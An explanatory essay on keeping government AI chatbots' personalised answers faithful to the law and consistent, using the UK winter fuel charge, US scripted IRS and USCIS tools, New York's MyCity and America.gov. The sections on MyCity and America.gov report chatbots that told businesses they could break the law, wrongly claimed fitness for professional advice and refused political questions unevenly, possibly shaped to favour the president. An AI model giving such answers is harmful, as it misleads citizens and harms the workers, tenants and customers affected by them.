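# Keeping Personally Tailored AI Answers Faithful and Consistent When They Speak for the State

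## What it means for a reworded answer to keep the meaning of a rule

Besides leaflets, websites and telephone lines, some governments now use chatbots to explain their rules on tax, benefits or immigration to the public. These chatbots are built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. They write a new answer to each question, so they word the same rule differently for each person, whereas a web page shows every reader the same words. The new wording may no longer match the rule, or two people in the same legal position may get answers that differ in meaning.

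Private chatbots also get such questions wrong, but people take a government chatbot's answer as the state's own account of the law. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, invited 1,000 people to try an early version of its assistant, GOV.UK Chat. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some of them underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name and the duty of care that goes with it, but does not give a number. People probably trust an answer even more when it closely fits their own case. The Administrative Conference of the United States warned in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) that people may rely too heavily on automated guidance because it seems personal.

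A chatbot's answer usually carries little legal weight. Parliament makes the rule, an agency decides how it applies to a particular person, published guidance explains it, and the chatbot rewords that guidance. *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service's public record of the tool, states that GOV.UK Chat "re-articulates" existing pages, makes no decisions and does not replace official advice. Its answers may still have some legal weight. Alison Young notes in *Judicial Review of Policies* that policies are not law either, yet they can create legitimate expectations, a public-law doctrine under which a court may hold an authority to a clear assurance it has given. Someone in government also still chooses how to express the law. The American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, quoted on the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, argue that agencies offering automated guidance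 are "inevitably making decisions about what the law is", or at least about how to represent it to the public.

### The winter fuel rule

Under the British rule on winter fuel payments, for example, the state pays most people over State Pension age between £100 and £300 towards their heating each winter. Starting with the winter 2025 payments, it takes the money back from those with higher incomes. The law is in section 57 and Schedule 10 of the *Finance Act 2026*. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, put the number of people affected at about 2.2 million in its policy paper *Winter Fuel Payments charge* (2025).

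Anyone who explains this rule makes several commitments, meaning claims about who must, may or need not do what, under which conditions, by when and for how much. HMRC recovers the payment from a person whose total income for the tax year exceeds £35,000. The policy paper takes its definition of "total income" from section 23 of the Income Tax Act 2007, where it means roughly all taxable income before the personal allowance. Only the person's own income counts, so one partner may have to repay while the other does not. HMRC takes back the whole payment, with no taper. The magazine *Tax Adviser* calls the threshold a cliff edge, since a pensioner whose income rises from £35,000 to £35,001 loses the entire payment. HMRC collects the money through the person's tax code, which determines how much tax a pension provider deducts, or through the tax return of anyone who files one. People can opt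 out of the payment in advance. HMRC's staff manual, in *PAYE14020*, also lists an exemption, regardless of income, for people who received Pension Credit, Universal Credit or one of three other benefits in a particular week of September.

### Tailoring the content and tailoring the form

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models answer questions about British government, describes the appeal of such models as information "adapted to a user's context and communicated according to their needs". The phrase combines two operations, adapting information and communicating it, that have very different legal consequences.

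Tailoring content means selecting the parts of a rule that apply to a person's legally relevant facts. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to the British public, works through the case of a married couple in *Winter fuel payment charge* (2026). Lucy has a taxable income of £36,600 and Stan has £14,500. A good answer tells Lucy that HMRC will take her payment back and tells Stan that he keeps his, so giving them the same answer would be a mistake. A widow who lives alone does not need to hear about partners.

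Tailoring the form of an answer means changing its wording, length, tone, language or reading level while keeping the facts the same. The Department for Work and Pensions did this in its Easy Read leaflet, *An introduction to Winter Fuel Payment* (2025), which uses short sentences and simple words. The leaflet keeps the test of total income over £35,000 but leaves out the point about a partner's income, the opt-out and the exempt benefits.

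Some details about a person are partly a matter of form and partly a matter of fact. Asking in Welsh is a matter of form. Living in Scotland is a matter of fact, because the payment there has a different name and people opt out through a different agency, though the £35,000 threshold is the same across the United Kingdom. Age is harder to classify. For winter 2026, people born before 28 September 1946 generally get a larger payment, so a date of birth should change the amount in the answer but not the income test. A system would be wrong to ignore age or to leave out conditions because someone sounded old.

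### The requirement

Write A(r, x, s) for the answer a system gives. Here r is the official rule (the statute, regulation or published guidance that the answer should convey), x is the person's legally relevant facts, and s is the style. Let C(A) be the set of commitments in the answer that matter to that person. Two conditions should then hold:

- C(A(r, x, s)) = C(A(r, x, s′)) for any two styles s and s′.
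- C(A(r, x, s)) ≠ C(A(r, x′, s)) whenever x and x′ fall on different sides of a legal line in r.

The commitments in an answer must stay the same when its wording changes from formal to chatty English, but they must change when the amount goes from £35,000 to £35,001. The formula has no separate term for who the person seems to be. If nationality or age matters under the rule, it is already part of x, and if it doesn't, it should have no effect. Answers are consistent when they make the same commitments to everyone with the same legally relevant facts. Only commitments that matter to the person are counted, because otherwise the first condition would forbid short answers.

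In practice the system has only what the person typed, not x. A woman who writes that her pension is £33,000 has not said whether she also receives interest, rent or wages, and the rule depends on all of them. The system can ask her about these or keep the condition in the answer ("if that is all your taxable income"), but it may not assume that they are zero.

A reworded answer is faithful if it adds no commitment that the official rule lacks and omits none that matters to the person asking. Consistency, by contrast, means that answers agree with one another.

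### Four versions of one answer

Suppose this woman lives alone, gets no means-tested benefits and earns £3,000 a year in interest on an ordinary savings account. She did not think to mention the interest. Her total income is £36,000, and HMRC will take her payment back. She might read any of these four texts, though only the first is real.

- Official text, from the GOV.UK guide *Winter Fuel Payment*: HMRC "will take your Winter Fuel Payment back" where a person's "total income is over £35,000". The page adds that a partner's income does not count, that HMRC usually collects through the tax code or the tax bill, and that people can opt out.
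- Plain version: "Add up all your taxable income for the year, including pensions, wages, rent and savings interest. If it comes to more than £35,000, the tax office takes back the whole payment through your tax code or tax return. Your partner's income makes no difference. You repay nothing if you were on Pension Credit, Universal Credit, Income Support, income-based Jobseeker's Allowance or income-related Employment and Support Allowance in the September qualifying week. You can also choose not to get the payment."
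- One-line reply: "HMRC takes the whole payment back if your total taxable income is over £35,000."
- Friendly version: "Good news! Your pension is under the £35,000 limit, so the winter fuel payment is yours to keep. Wrap up warm!"

| Commitment | Official text | Plain | One line | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test is total income over £35,000 | keeps | keeps | keeps | changes to "pension" |
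| Only the person's own income counts | keeps | keeps | drops | drops |
| HMRC takes back the whole payment | keeps | keeps | keeps | changes to none of it |
| HMRC collects through the tax code or tax return | keeps | keeps | drops | drops |
| People may opt out | keeps | keeps | drops | drops |
| Recipients of five benefits are exempt | drops | keeps | drops | drops |

The one-line reply drops four of the six commitments but is still close to faithful for this woman, because she has no partner and receives no benefits. It is arguable whether the missing opt-out counts against the reply, since HMRC gets the money either way and opting out would only spare her the deductions. For a married man, or a woman on Universal Credit, the same reply might omit the only commitment that mattered.

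The friendly version replaces one term with another, which changes the answer from yes to no. This is semantic drift, a change in an answer's commitments caused by rewording. The friendly tone did not require it, since a cheerful answer can still include the words "if you have no other income". *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which GOV.UK Chat opened with a confident no when LITRG asked about a £33,000 pension. A pensioner who believed such an answer would set nothing aside for the charge. On a typical payment of £200, HMRC would deduct about £17 a month over a year, and she might have missed the deadline for opting out. The 900,000 or so affected people who file tax returns face a further risk, because HMRC expects them to check that the charge appears on the return and to add it if it does not.

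The official *Winter Fuel Payment* guide itself omits the exemption from the charge for people on the five benefits. The exemption depends on one week in September and the income test on a whole tax year, so a person can meet both, and the page is misleading for anyone who does. A checker who compared a chatbot's answer with that page alone would find nothing wrong.

### Other words, same rule

The accountancy body ACCA, in *Recovery of 2025 winter fuel payments*, describes the threshold as applying to "total individual income from their private pension, state pension and any other sources". This wording shares few words with the GOV.UK sentence but expresses the same commitment, and arguably conveys it better, because nobody could take it to mean the pension alone. Changing "total income" to "pension" in the GOV.UK sentence would keep nearly all of its words but change the rule. Counting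 shared words would wrongly rate that altered sentence as more faithful than ACCA's, so automatic measures of drift have to look at meaning.

An answer that copies the official words can also mislead. LITRG points out that interest on an ISA, a tax-free savings account, does not count towards the £35,000. A pensioner with £34,900 of taxable income and £200 of ISA interest who reads the official term "total income" in its everyday sense will add the two, get £35,100 and expect to repay. In the *Conclusion* of *Automated Agencies* (2025), Blank and Osofsky see a trade-off between representing the law accurately and presenting it in terms that people understand. That trade-off often exists, but here the technical term misleads the lay reader, and adding "leave out ISA interest" would make the answer longer but both clearer and more accurate.

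Small errors in wording can matter even when they don't change how much money a person ends up with. South Derbyshire District Council's web page *Winter Fuel Payments 2025/26* told people with incomes over £35,000 that they "will not be entitled" and that HMRC would take the payment back. Under the actual rule, they are entitled to the full payment, and HMRC then imposes a separate tax charge of the same amount. Somebody who believed they were not entitled would see no reason to opt out.

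### How a language model writes the answer

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches official pages and a language model writes an answer from them. According to the Government Digital Service, software splits GOV.UK pages into chunks by heading, and a smaller kind of model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the question in the same way, finds the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the language model with the question. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the question, the chunks, its instructions and what it has written so far, and the software picks one.

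This basic design has no separate step for working out what the rule requires before choosing the words. The model chooses between "total income" and "your pension" as possible continuations of the same sentence. An instruction to be brief or cheerful shifts the probabilities of all the words at once, including the ones that carry a condition. The facts and the style also arrive mixed together in the user's question and in earlier messages, which GOV.UK Chat uses as context according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). So although A(r, x, s) has three separate inputs, the model receives a single run of text. Many current models write out working notes before they answer, which can help, but the notes are also generated text, and nothing forces the final wording to follow them. Retrieval makes it likely that the model receives the right page, but it does not ensure that every condition on the page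 reaches the answer.

Older government assistants avoid this problem by selecting prewritten passages instead of generating text. Sarah Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that the program chooses a passage based on the user's inputs, so the same inputs should always return the same words. Such a system is consistent by design, but it can still be wrong. If it told people above £35,000 that they must repay half of their winter fuel payment, everyone above the line would read the same false statement, everyone below it would read something else, and both conditions on A(r, x, s) would hold. The UNC School of Law (2025), reporting from the launch of *Automated Agencies*, described Osofsky's finding that automated guidance can oversimplify the law and give incorrect advice. Answers that are faithful in every case will also be consistent, but consistency does not guarantee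 that they are faithful. The danger is that consistency is much easier to test, since a tester can compare answers without knowing any law. A uniform error can at least be fixed for everyone with a single correction. An error that appears only when people ask in a chatty tone or in halting English may go unnoticed for a long time, and the people it misleads have no way of knowing that others got a better answer.

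## The US tax and immigration assistants: scripted answers that simplify the law

The US federal government has used assistants with prewritten answers for more than fifteen years, and legal scholars have studied two of them closely. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs the Interactive Tax Assistant. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for green cards and citizenship, runs the chatbot Emma. Officials write and approve every answer in advance, so any mistake comes from people, not a language model.

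### How the two tools work

The Interactive Tax Assistant began as a tool to make IRS telephone answers more consistent. Staff used to look up answers in printed publications, and they sometimes gave callers conflicting replies to the same question. In 2008 the IRS gave them a program that supplied questions to ask the caller and then an answer to read out. The agency concluded that replies became faster, more consistent and more accurate, and in 2010 it put a version of the program on its website. This history comes from *Automated Agencies*, a 2023 law review article by Blank and Osofsky, who later published a book with the same title.

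The public version is a decision tree. A user picks a topic, such as "Can I Deduct My Medical and Dental Expenses?", from a list that had 55 entries in January 2021, then answers a series of questions with set options. Users can't mention facts that the options leave out. Each choice determines the next question, and the last one leads to a screen headed "Answers". Users who make the same choices always see the same words.

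Emma, a chatbot that USCIS launched in December 2015, lets people type questions in their own words, without what USCIS calls "government speak". Software identifies the question's topic and displays the text that officials have written for it, often opening a related web page underneath. Everyone whose question is matched to the same topic gets the same text. Emma is still a little less predictable than the tax tool, because rephrasing a question may match it to a different topic and USCIS adjusts the matching over time.

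### Where the answers depart from the law

In *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) describe their research from 2019 to 2023 on every federal agency's automated guidance, which concentrated on these two tools. They asked the tools questions and compared the answers with statutes, regulations and court decisions. In autumn 2021 they also held ten interviews with officials, mostly at agencies that already had well-developed tools. They did not interview users. They looked for telling examples instead of sampling answers, so the study shows what kinds of error occur but not how often.

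Suppose a car salesman wants to take an MBA so that he can become a manager at his dealership. The tax tool asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade. He clicks "no" because he doesn't, and a few questions later he reads that the cost is deductible. The courts have not settled whether it is. The Tax Court allowed such deductions in *Sherman* (1977) and *Allemeier* (2005) but refused them in *Schneider* (1983) and *Link* (1988), and the IRS has challenged many of them. The tool's answer favours the salesman but does not bind the IRS, so if he is audited he may owe the tax with interest and possibly a penalty.

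In another example, the tool's answer is unfavorable to the taxpayer. A university offers a swimmer a scholarship for as long as she is eligible to compete, which includes meeting fitness and health requirements, and it may also require her to appear at fundraising events. Her parents use the tool to find out whether the money counts as income. They have to choose how much of it was "payment for services" that she had to perform to receive it. They think of the swim meets and the fundraising, choose "All", and read that the scholarship is taxable. But in Revenue Ruling 77-263, the IRS treated athletic scholarships as tax-free, provided the university does not cancel them when a student cannot take part, for instance after an injury.

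Blank and Osofsky's swimmer is an imperfect test of that ruling. Her offer letter seems to make the money depend on her health, so the IRS might well be entitled to tax it. But the tool has no question about whether the scholarship can be cancelled. If the parents of a swimmer whose scholarship would continue after an injury made the same choices, they would get the same answer, which would be wrong for them.

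The tool always gives the same answer for the same clicks, but people in the same legal position may click differently. In this example, parents who thought of swimming as a sport rather than a service would have chosen another option, and might have read that the same scholarship was tax-free.

Emma's difficulties come from filing each question under a single topic. Suppose a permanent resident wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative, and asks whether permanent residents can leave the country for that long. In Blank and Osofsky's test, Emma answered that travel of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". That is correct, but incomplete for anyone who hopes to become a citizen. Naturalisation normally requires five years of continuous residence, and under the regulations an absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity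 unless the applicant can persuade USCIS that it did not. The warning was on another USCIS page, which the resident would have found only by clicking a link about "physical presence" and reading the page that opened beneath the chat. A lawyer would probably have asked whether she planned to naturalise.

The assistant gave the same text when they asked about an absence of more than a year, this time with a woman in mind who had a weak immune system and had sat out the pandemic in Canada. She would gather from the answer and the web page below it that she might not be let back in. But officers were deciding such cases individually and making allowance for the pandemic, so she might stay away when she could have gone home. It is hard to blame USCIS much for this, since a hint of leniency could have sent other people to the border only for officers to turn them back. Still, the law treated the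 two women's absences differently, and because the assistant asked no follow-up question, each had to work out which part of the answer applied to her.

### Simplexity

Scholars call this pattern simplexity. *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) defines it as the government explaining the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to make it simpler.

Simplexity takes three forms. An agency may present unsettled law as settled, as with the MBA. It may omit exceptions or requirements. The tax tool, for instance, gave an unqualified yes to anyone who selected "artificial teeth", although Blank and Osofsky read the tax code as allowing the deduction only where the teeth correct a deformity caused by a congenital abnormality, an injury or a disfiguring disease. Or the agency may add a gloss, an interpretation of its own that the formal law does not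 contain. Emma's text on K visas, which are for the fiancés of American citizens, comes close to this. It states that their purpose was "to speed up the immigration process". A federal appeals court described the purpose more narrowly in *Akram v. Holder* (2013), as letting families enter the country temporarily while they wait, sometimes for years, for permanent visas. This gloss is fairly harmless, since a couple mostly wants to know when they can be together.

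The duty to write plainly pushes agencies towards simplexity. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to address the public in clear, concise and well-organised language. Leaving out an exception makes an explanation more concise, but the exception is still in the statute, and a check on style will not catch the omission. The officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed felt this pressure more strongly with chatbots than with leaflets. One had concluded from user tests that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content", and aimed for answers that were "super concise".

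The officials were also sure that their answers were right, and one insisted that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate" because the agency had approved all of it. On this view, a tool can fail only by matching a question to the wrong text or finding none, and agencies measured their tools accordingly. USCIS reported in 2020 that Emma had a success rate of 93% in English and 90% in Spanish, and that it had greatly reduced "I don't know" replies. The answer about eight months abroad would presumably count as a success because it was on topic.

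### What readers take from the answers

Whether an omission does harm depends on how readers understand the text. Cauble (2026), in *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*, surveyed 2,191 American adults. Each read about a taxpayer with a tax problem involving a prize, artificial teeth, teeth whitening or the cost of a trip. They also read an extract from an IRS publication, screenshots of the Interactive Tax Assistant, or an invented telephone call that followed the tool's questions. Across the twelve resulting groups, the share of people who came away with a wrong or at least doubtful idea of the law ranged from 29% to 95%.

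Depending on the group, between 53% and 75% of these people were very or extremely confident in their reading. The range was 53% to 76% among people who had understood the law correctly, so confidence did not indicate whether someone was right. Cauble deliberately chose guidance that was open to misreading, so her figures are not an error rate for IRS guidance as a whole.

The printed publications misled many people too. The main difference was that the tool sometimes left out exceptions or mentioned them only after the main answer. This tended to help readers when the exception did not apply to the taxpayer in the story and to hurt them when it did. Cauble had thought that the tool's long list of questions might make people trust it more, but readers were no more confident in its answers than in the publications. This is some evidence against the worry that people trust guidance more when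 it seems personal, although people who look at screenshots of a stranger's session may react differently from people sorting out their own taxes.

Readability tests would not have revealed this problem, because they rely on features like word and sentence length, and leaving out an exception doesn't make a text harder to read. By one such test, reading the extracts from IRS publications required between about 7 and 12.5 years of schooling.

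### The case for the tools

Without these tools, many people would get no answer. In 2021 IRS staff picked up only 11% of the calls they received, and a printed IRS guide can run to hundreds of pages. The tax tool is always open, and the IRS estimates that its questions on dental expenses take fifteen minutes. Once an agency has written an answer, showing it to one more person costs almost nothing. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that the tax tool had more than five million visits in 2020 and gets over two and a half million in a normal year. By 2020 Emma had answered more than 35 million questions from 11 million people. The Washington Times (2026) reported 25 million sessions with the IRS's other chatbots and voice bots in the previous year's filing season.

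Many of the answers are also correct. In April 2020, a taxpayer who asked about the filing deadline learned after a few clicks that the IRS had moved it to 15 July because of the pandemic. Even a simplified explanation is usually more helpful than the statute. Cauble cites a 1980s experiment in which accounting students answered more questions correctly, and in less time, with a commercial explanation of a tax provision than with the provision itself. Neither she nor Blank and Osofsky argue that informal guidance does more harm than good. Blank and Osofsky point out that a law simple enough to need no explanation would be worse at directing benefits to the right people, and that a complex law the government never explained would be hard to reconcile with democracy.

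This defence works well for deadlines and forms. It is weaker for questions that depend on a person's circumstances, where errors are a greater risk for taxpayers without an accountant, who may stop at the "Answers" screen rather than get a second opinion. Errors against the user are also the least likely to be discovered. If someone wrongly reports a scholarship as income and pays the tax, the IRS has no reason to contact them. The savings for agencies are uncertain too, because Emma was built partly to reduce calls to USCIS but did not reduce them substantially.

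### The recommendations of 2022

Much of this research was for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures but cannot compel them. In June 2022, ACUS adopted twenty recommendations on automated legal guidance. It endorsed plain language and encouraged agencies to consider such tools, but asked them to weigh the danger of oversimplifying the law. Where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, ACUS recommended that agencies be open about the limits of their advice and, as far as practicable, link to the statutes and decisions behind it. It also recommended that they publish the scripted questions and responses in full, along with a searchable archive of changes. Readers could then see every branch of the decision tree at once, instead of only the one their answers lead to.

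Other recommendations say users should be able to reach a human being, report errors and keep a dated record of the exchange. ACUS was more cautious about liability than its researchers, Blank and Osofsky. They wanted people to be able to hold an agency to any statement its tool makes identically to all users, and to cite any of the tool's answers as a defence against penalties. ACUS asked agencies only to consider such a defence and to announce their position prominently.

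The response has been patchy. Blank and Osofsky note that the tax tool offered no downloadable record of a session until ACUS adopted its recommendation, which implies that the IRS has since added one. According to Nepyork's *USCIS Encourages Use of Existing Live Chat Feature with Virtual Assistant Emma*, people whose questions Emma cannot answer can reach live help on weekdays. But USCIS's page introducing Emma, last updated in April 2018, gives an address for feedback and no warning about how far people may rely on the answers. As of the 2021 interviews, no agency had a public archive of old answers or appeared to be planning one.

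### The 2026 audit

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, has since examined how well the agency supervises its scripted tools. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) covers a chatbot separate from the Interactive Tax Assistant. The IRS's collection staff introduced this chatbot in December 2021 for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. It gives preprogrammed responses on set topics, and IRS officials confirmed that it uses no generative AI.

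In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found responses that needed improvement on 29 of them (14%). Some gave a broken link, and one offered a form without instructions for filling it in. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box, and for 44 of them (83%) the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. Entering "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced lines of computer code. These faults differ from those Blank and Osofsky found, because the auditors' examples involve missing or unusable information, not misstated law.

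The Spanish version had no search box, and TIGTA objected that taxpayers should get equal treatment in both languages. The English search box performed poorly, so Spanish speakers may not have lost much. But a fixed script evidently does not guarantee the same service in two languages unless someone keeps the versions consistent.

The IRS had no way to notice any of this. It had set no performance measures for the chatbot. Users could answer two survey questions at the end of a session, and a message then told them that the IRS was collecting the information to improve its service. Officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. In other IRS surveys, 80% of taxpayers found the agency's chatbots unhelpful, according to MeriTalk's coverage of the National Taxpayer Advocate's annual report to Congress.

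The figures for live chat, in which people message IRS staff after leaving the chatbot, were also unreliable. One record showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows three. For 2023 and 2024, the reports contained 613,056 chats but 635,684 outcomes, because staff sometimes entered several outcomes for one chat and sometimes none. By these figures, 54% of live chats ended without a resolution, but TIGTA cautioned that the data were not reliable enough for a precise count. The 54% also includes 136,838 chats that people abandoned before reaching anyone. The IRS nevertheless made live chat permanent in June 2025. It also claimed in an internal document that the automated chatbots had reduced telephone demand, but could not substantiate this. The agency agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had fixed the links and the insufficient responses.

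### Errors that need no language model

The officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed wanted every answer to be authoritative, so they did not let software compose legal guidance. This prevented semantic drift, because users received the approved text unchanged. The errors arose earlier, when someone decided which questions to ask and which exceptions to leave out.

Repeating the MBA questions would never reveal that the courts disagree, and the agencies believed their lawyers had already checked the law. Replacing the script with a language model would not fix this if the model worked from the same simplified pages, because even a perfectly faithful rewording would omit whatever those pages omit.

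## New York's MyCity chatbot and America.gov: generated answers under an official name

In October 2023, New York City Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched the MyCity chatbot for business owners. Unlike the scripted federal tools, it wrote a new answer to each question, using Microsoft's Azure AI services. In its announcement, quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The federal government followed on 29 September 2026 with America.gov, a chatbot for federal services of every kind. Much of what outsiders know about how either system behaves comes from journalists who asked it questions and saved the replies.

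### Wrong answers about settled rules

Reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published their tests of MyCity on 29 March 2024. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a republication of that article, describes the chatbot's information as often incomplete and at worst "dangerously inaccurate", a phrase that Engadget attributes to a housing policy expert. The Associated Press asked more questions the following week, and Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported further false answers. Five of the errors look like this beside the actual rules:

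| Question | MyCity's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| May a business take a cut of its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| May a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| May a landlord discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances |
| May an employer fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment? | Yes | No |
| Must businesses compost? | No | Yes, under a city waste programme |

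None of these questions is hard. American courts disagree about whether an MBA is deductible, but New York's law on cash is clear, and it was three years old when the chatbot launched. Microsoft told the Associated Press that it was working with the city to keep the outputs "grounded on the city's official documentation". The model was presumably meant to follow official pages, so either it did not receive the right ones or it did not follow them. MyCity got the basic rule backwards, whereas the scripted federal tools mostly left out exceptions.

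All five errors favour the business that asks, at least until an inspector or a lawyer gets involved. The first people harmed are often waiters, tenants or customers, who don't know what the chatbot told the owner.

Other answers were too absurd to do much harm. When the Associated Press asked about cheese that a rodent had nibbled, the chatbot replied, "Yes, you can still serve the cheese to customers if it has rat bites," and added that the restaurant should inform the customers. Plausible errors are more dangerous, since an owner who does not know the law on tips has no reason to doubt a fluent but wrong answer. Because the reporters were looking for faults, their examples do not show how often the chatbot was wrong.

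### The same question, asked again

After the first article appeared, a tenants' lawyer named Tyrrell asked MyCity whether New Yorkers may withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs. He posted a screenshot of the answer, a firm no. The Markup then entered the same words twice. Both replies differed drastically from the one Tyrrell got, and one contained the phrases "an AI language model" and "not a lawyer", which the reporters had not seen in any earlier answer.

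Chance could explain this. The software usually picks at random among the likely next words, so the same question can produce different answers even if nobody changes the system. But the city was also trying to fix the chatbot that week, and the new phrases look like the result of a new instruction. The reporters concluded only that the chatbot "may be undergoing changes". Either cause would be equally bad for a tenant deciding whether to pay this month's rent.

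### A stronger disclaimer

The city kept the chatbot online but replaced the warning that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content" with a more prominent one. In the new warning, the city called the chatbot "a beta product", asked users to double-check its answers through the links provided, and told them not to treat its responses as "legal or professional advice". The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for this purpose, and it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." The city had evidently rewritten the warning without changing the chatbot's answers about its own use.

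A spokesperson for the city's technology office defended the tool to Engadget by pointing to its beta label and disclaimers. Adams argued that new technology improves by letting users find problems, and his chief adviser compared the chatbot to the online map service MapQuest in its early days. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had earlier praised the chatbot for serving people around the clock without putting them on hold.

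Like the scripted tools, MyCity has the advantage of being always available. But a shopkeeper who refuses cash on its advice may not learn for months that the advice was wrong, and is unlikely to report the error before then. Those who caught MyCity's mistakes mostly knew the law already or had the time to look it up. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Offenhartz that Adams's approach was "reckless and irresponsible".

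The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. He cited it as an example of waste while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February, 22 months after the first report of its errors, the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended".

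### What America.gov offers

The National Design Studio, a White House team, built America.gov, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, operates it. People can type a question, speak it or attach a document without an account. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) lists benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility among the chatbot's topics. Other example topics include replacing a Social Security card and comparing plans under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people.

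*Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the site does not prominently identify its models, but Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, has named them as Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The site claims to turn "29,000 websites into one", with every answer drawn from official pages and linked to them. It also says people get better answers if they give details, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances". This invites people to have a rule's content tailored to them, which is useful but gives the model more chances to apply the rule to the wrong facts.

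The site also declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice, and it does not offer "campaign or party information". The limit on advice is blurry. Scribner tried a question that the site suggests, "How can I invest in my child's future?" The reply began by ruling out investment, tax and legal advice, then described ways families typically invest, such as Trump Accounts. When the Associated Press asked about Donald Trump running for president in 2028, the chatbot quoted the constitutional limit of two elections, noted that he had already won two, and added, "I am not giving legal advice." Even with that disclaimer, the reply makes a commitment about who may be elected.

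Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and found that it got some right and some wrong (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Its health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A wrong answer could therefore come from the model departing from the official page or from an error on the page itself. A doctor who checks the answer against medical evidence will catch both kinds of mistake, but has to read the cited page to tell them apart.

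### Political questions in the first two days

At launch, America.gov answered several questions on which Trump disputes the official record. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, quotes its replies that federal sources did not show widespread fraud changing the 2020 result, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions. When reporters asked about the election again while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same response when they asked whether Trump had ever been impeached or convicted of a felony.

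The next morning, users got different results. At about 9:15, Lotz, a reporter for the news site Axios, asked who won in 2020, and the chatbot refused to answer: "I do not provide political commentary, including election results" (*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz 2026). It also refused an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. In Florida, the response depended on whether the user asked who won or what federal sources recorded about it. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz again.

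The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the second day the chatbot declined a question about election fraud that it had answered on the first. Also on the second day, it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, citing official price data.

Nobody outside the government has established the cause of the refusals. The headline on Weissert's report attributes them to the White House, but The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide "the most accurate and reliable" information. GSA did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and when reporters asked the chatbot, it replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

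David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, offered Lotz some innocent explanations. The model may treat questions about the election as borderline too political, so that it answers or refuses them by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently. The site also reuses stored answers for up to two hours, so some users may have seen earlier ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but also thought the guardrails might be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

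The timing suggests a deliberate change, since the first refusals came within hours of the launch and after the chatbot had contradicted Trump in public. But chance could explain Wednesday's mixed results and the return of the answers that afternoon at least as well. The operator may also have introduced a restriction gradually and then withdrawn it. The site already excluded campaign information on the first day, so the models may have had an instruction about politics from the start and applied it unevenly.

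A government could have good reasons to keep a benefits chatbot out of arguments about elections. It could equally decide to treat certified election results like any other official information. Either policy is easy to announce, and users would then know that the chatbot refused a question because of the policy, not because information is missing from the official record.

### Contradiction, chance and silent change

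MyCity's answer on tips contradicted the rule. Generated answers can also change for two reasons that the formula A(r, x, s), with its rule, facts and style, leaves out. The first is random variation, in which chance differences in wording change an answer's commitments even though r, x, s and the system version, v, are the same. The second is a silent change, in which the operator changes v to v′ without telling users. The version includes the models, their hidden instructions, any filters and the stock of official pages.

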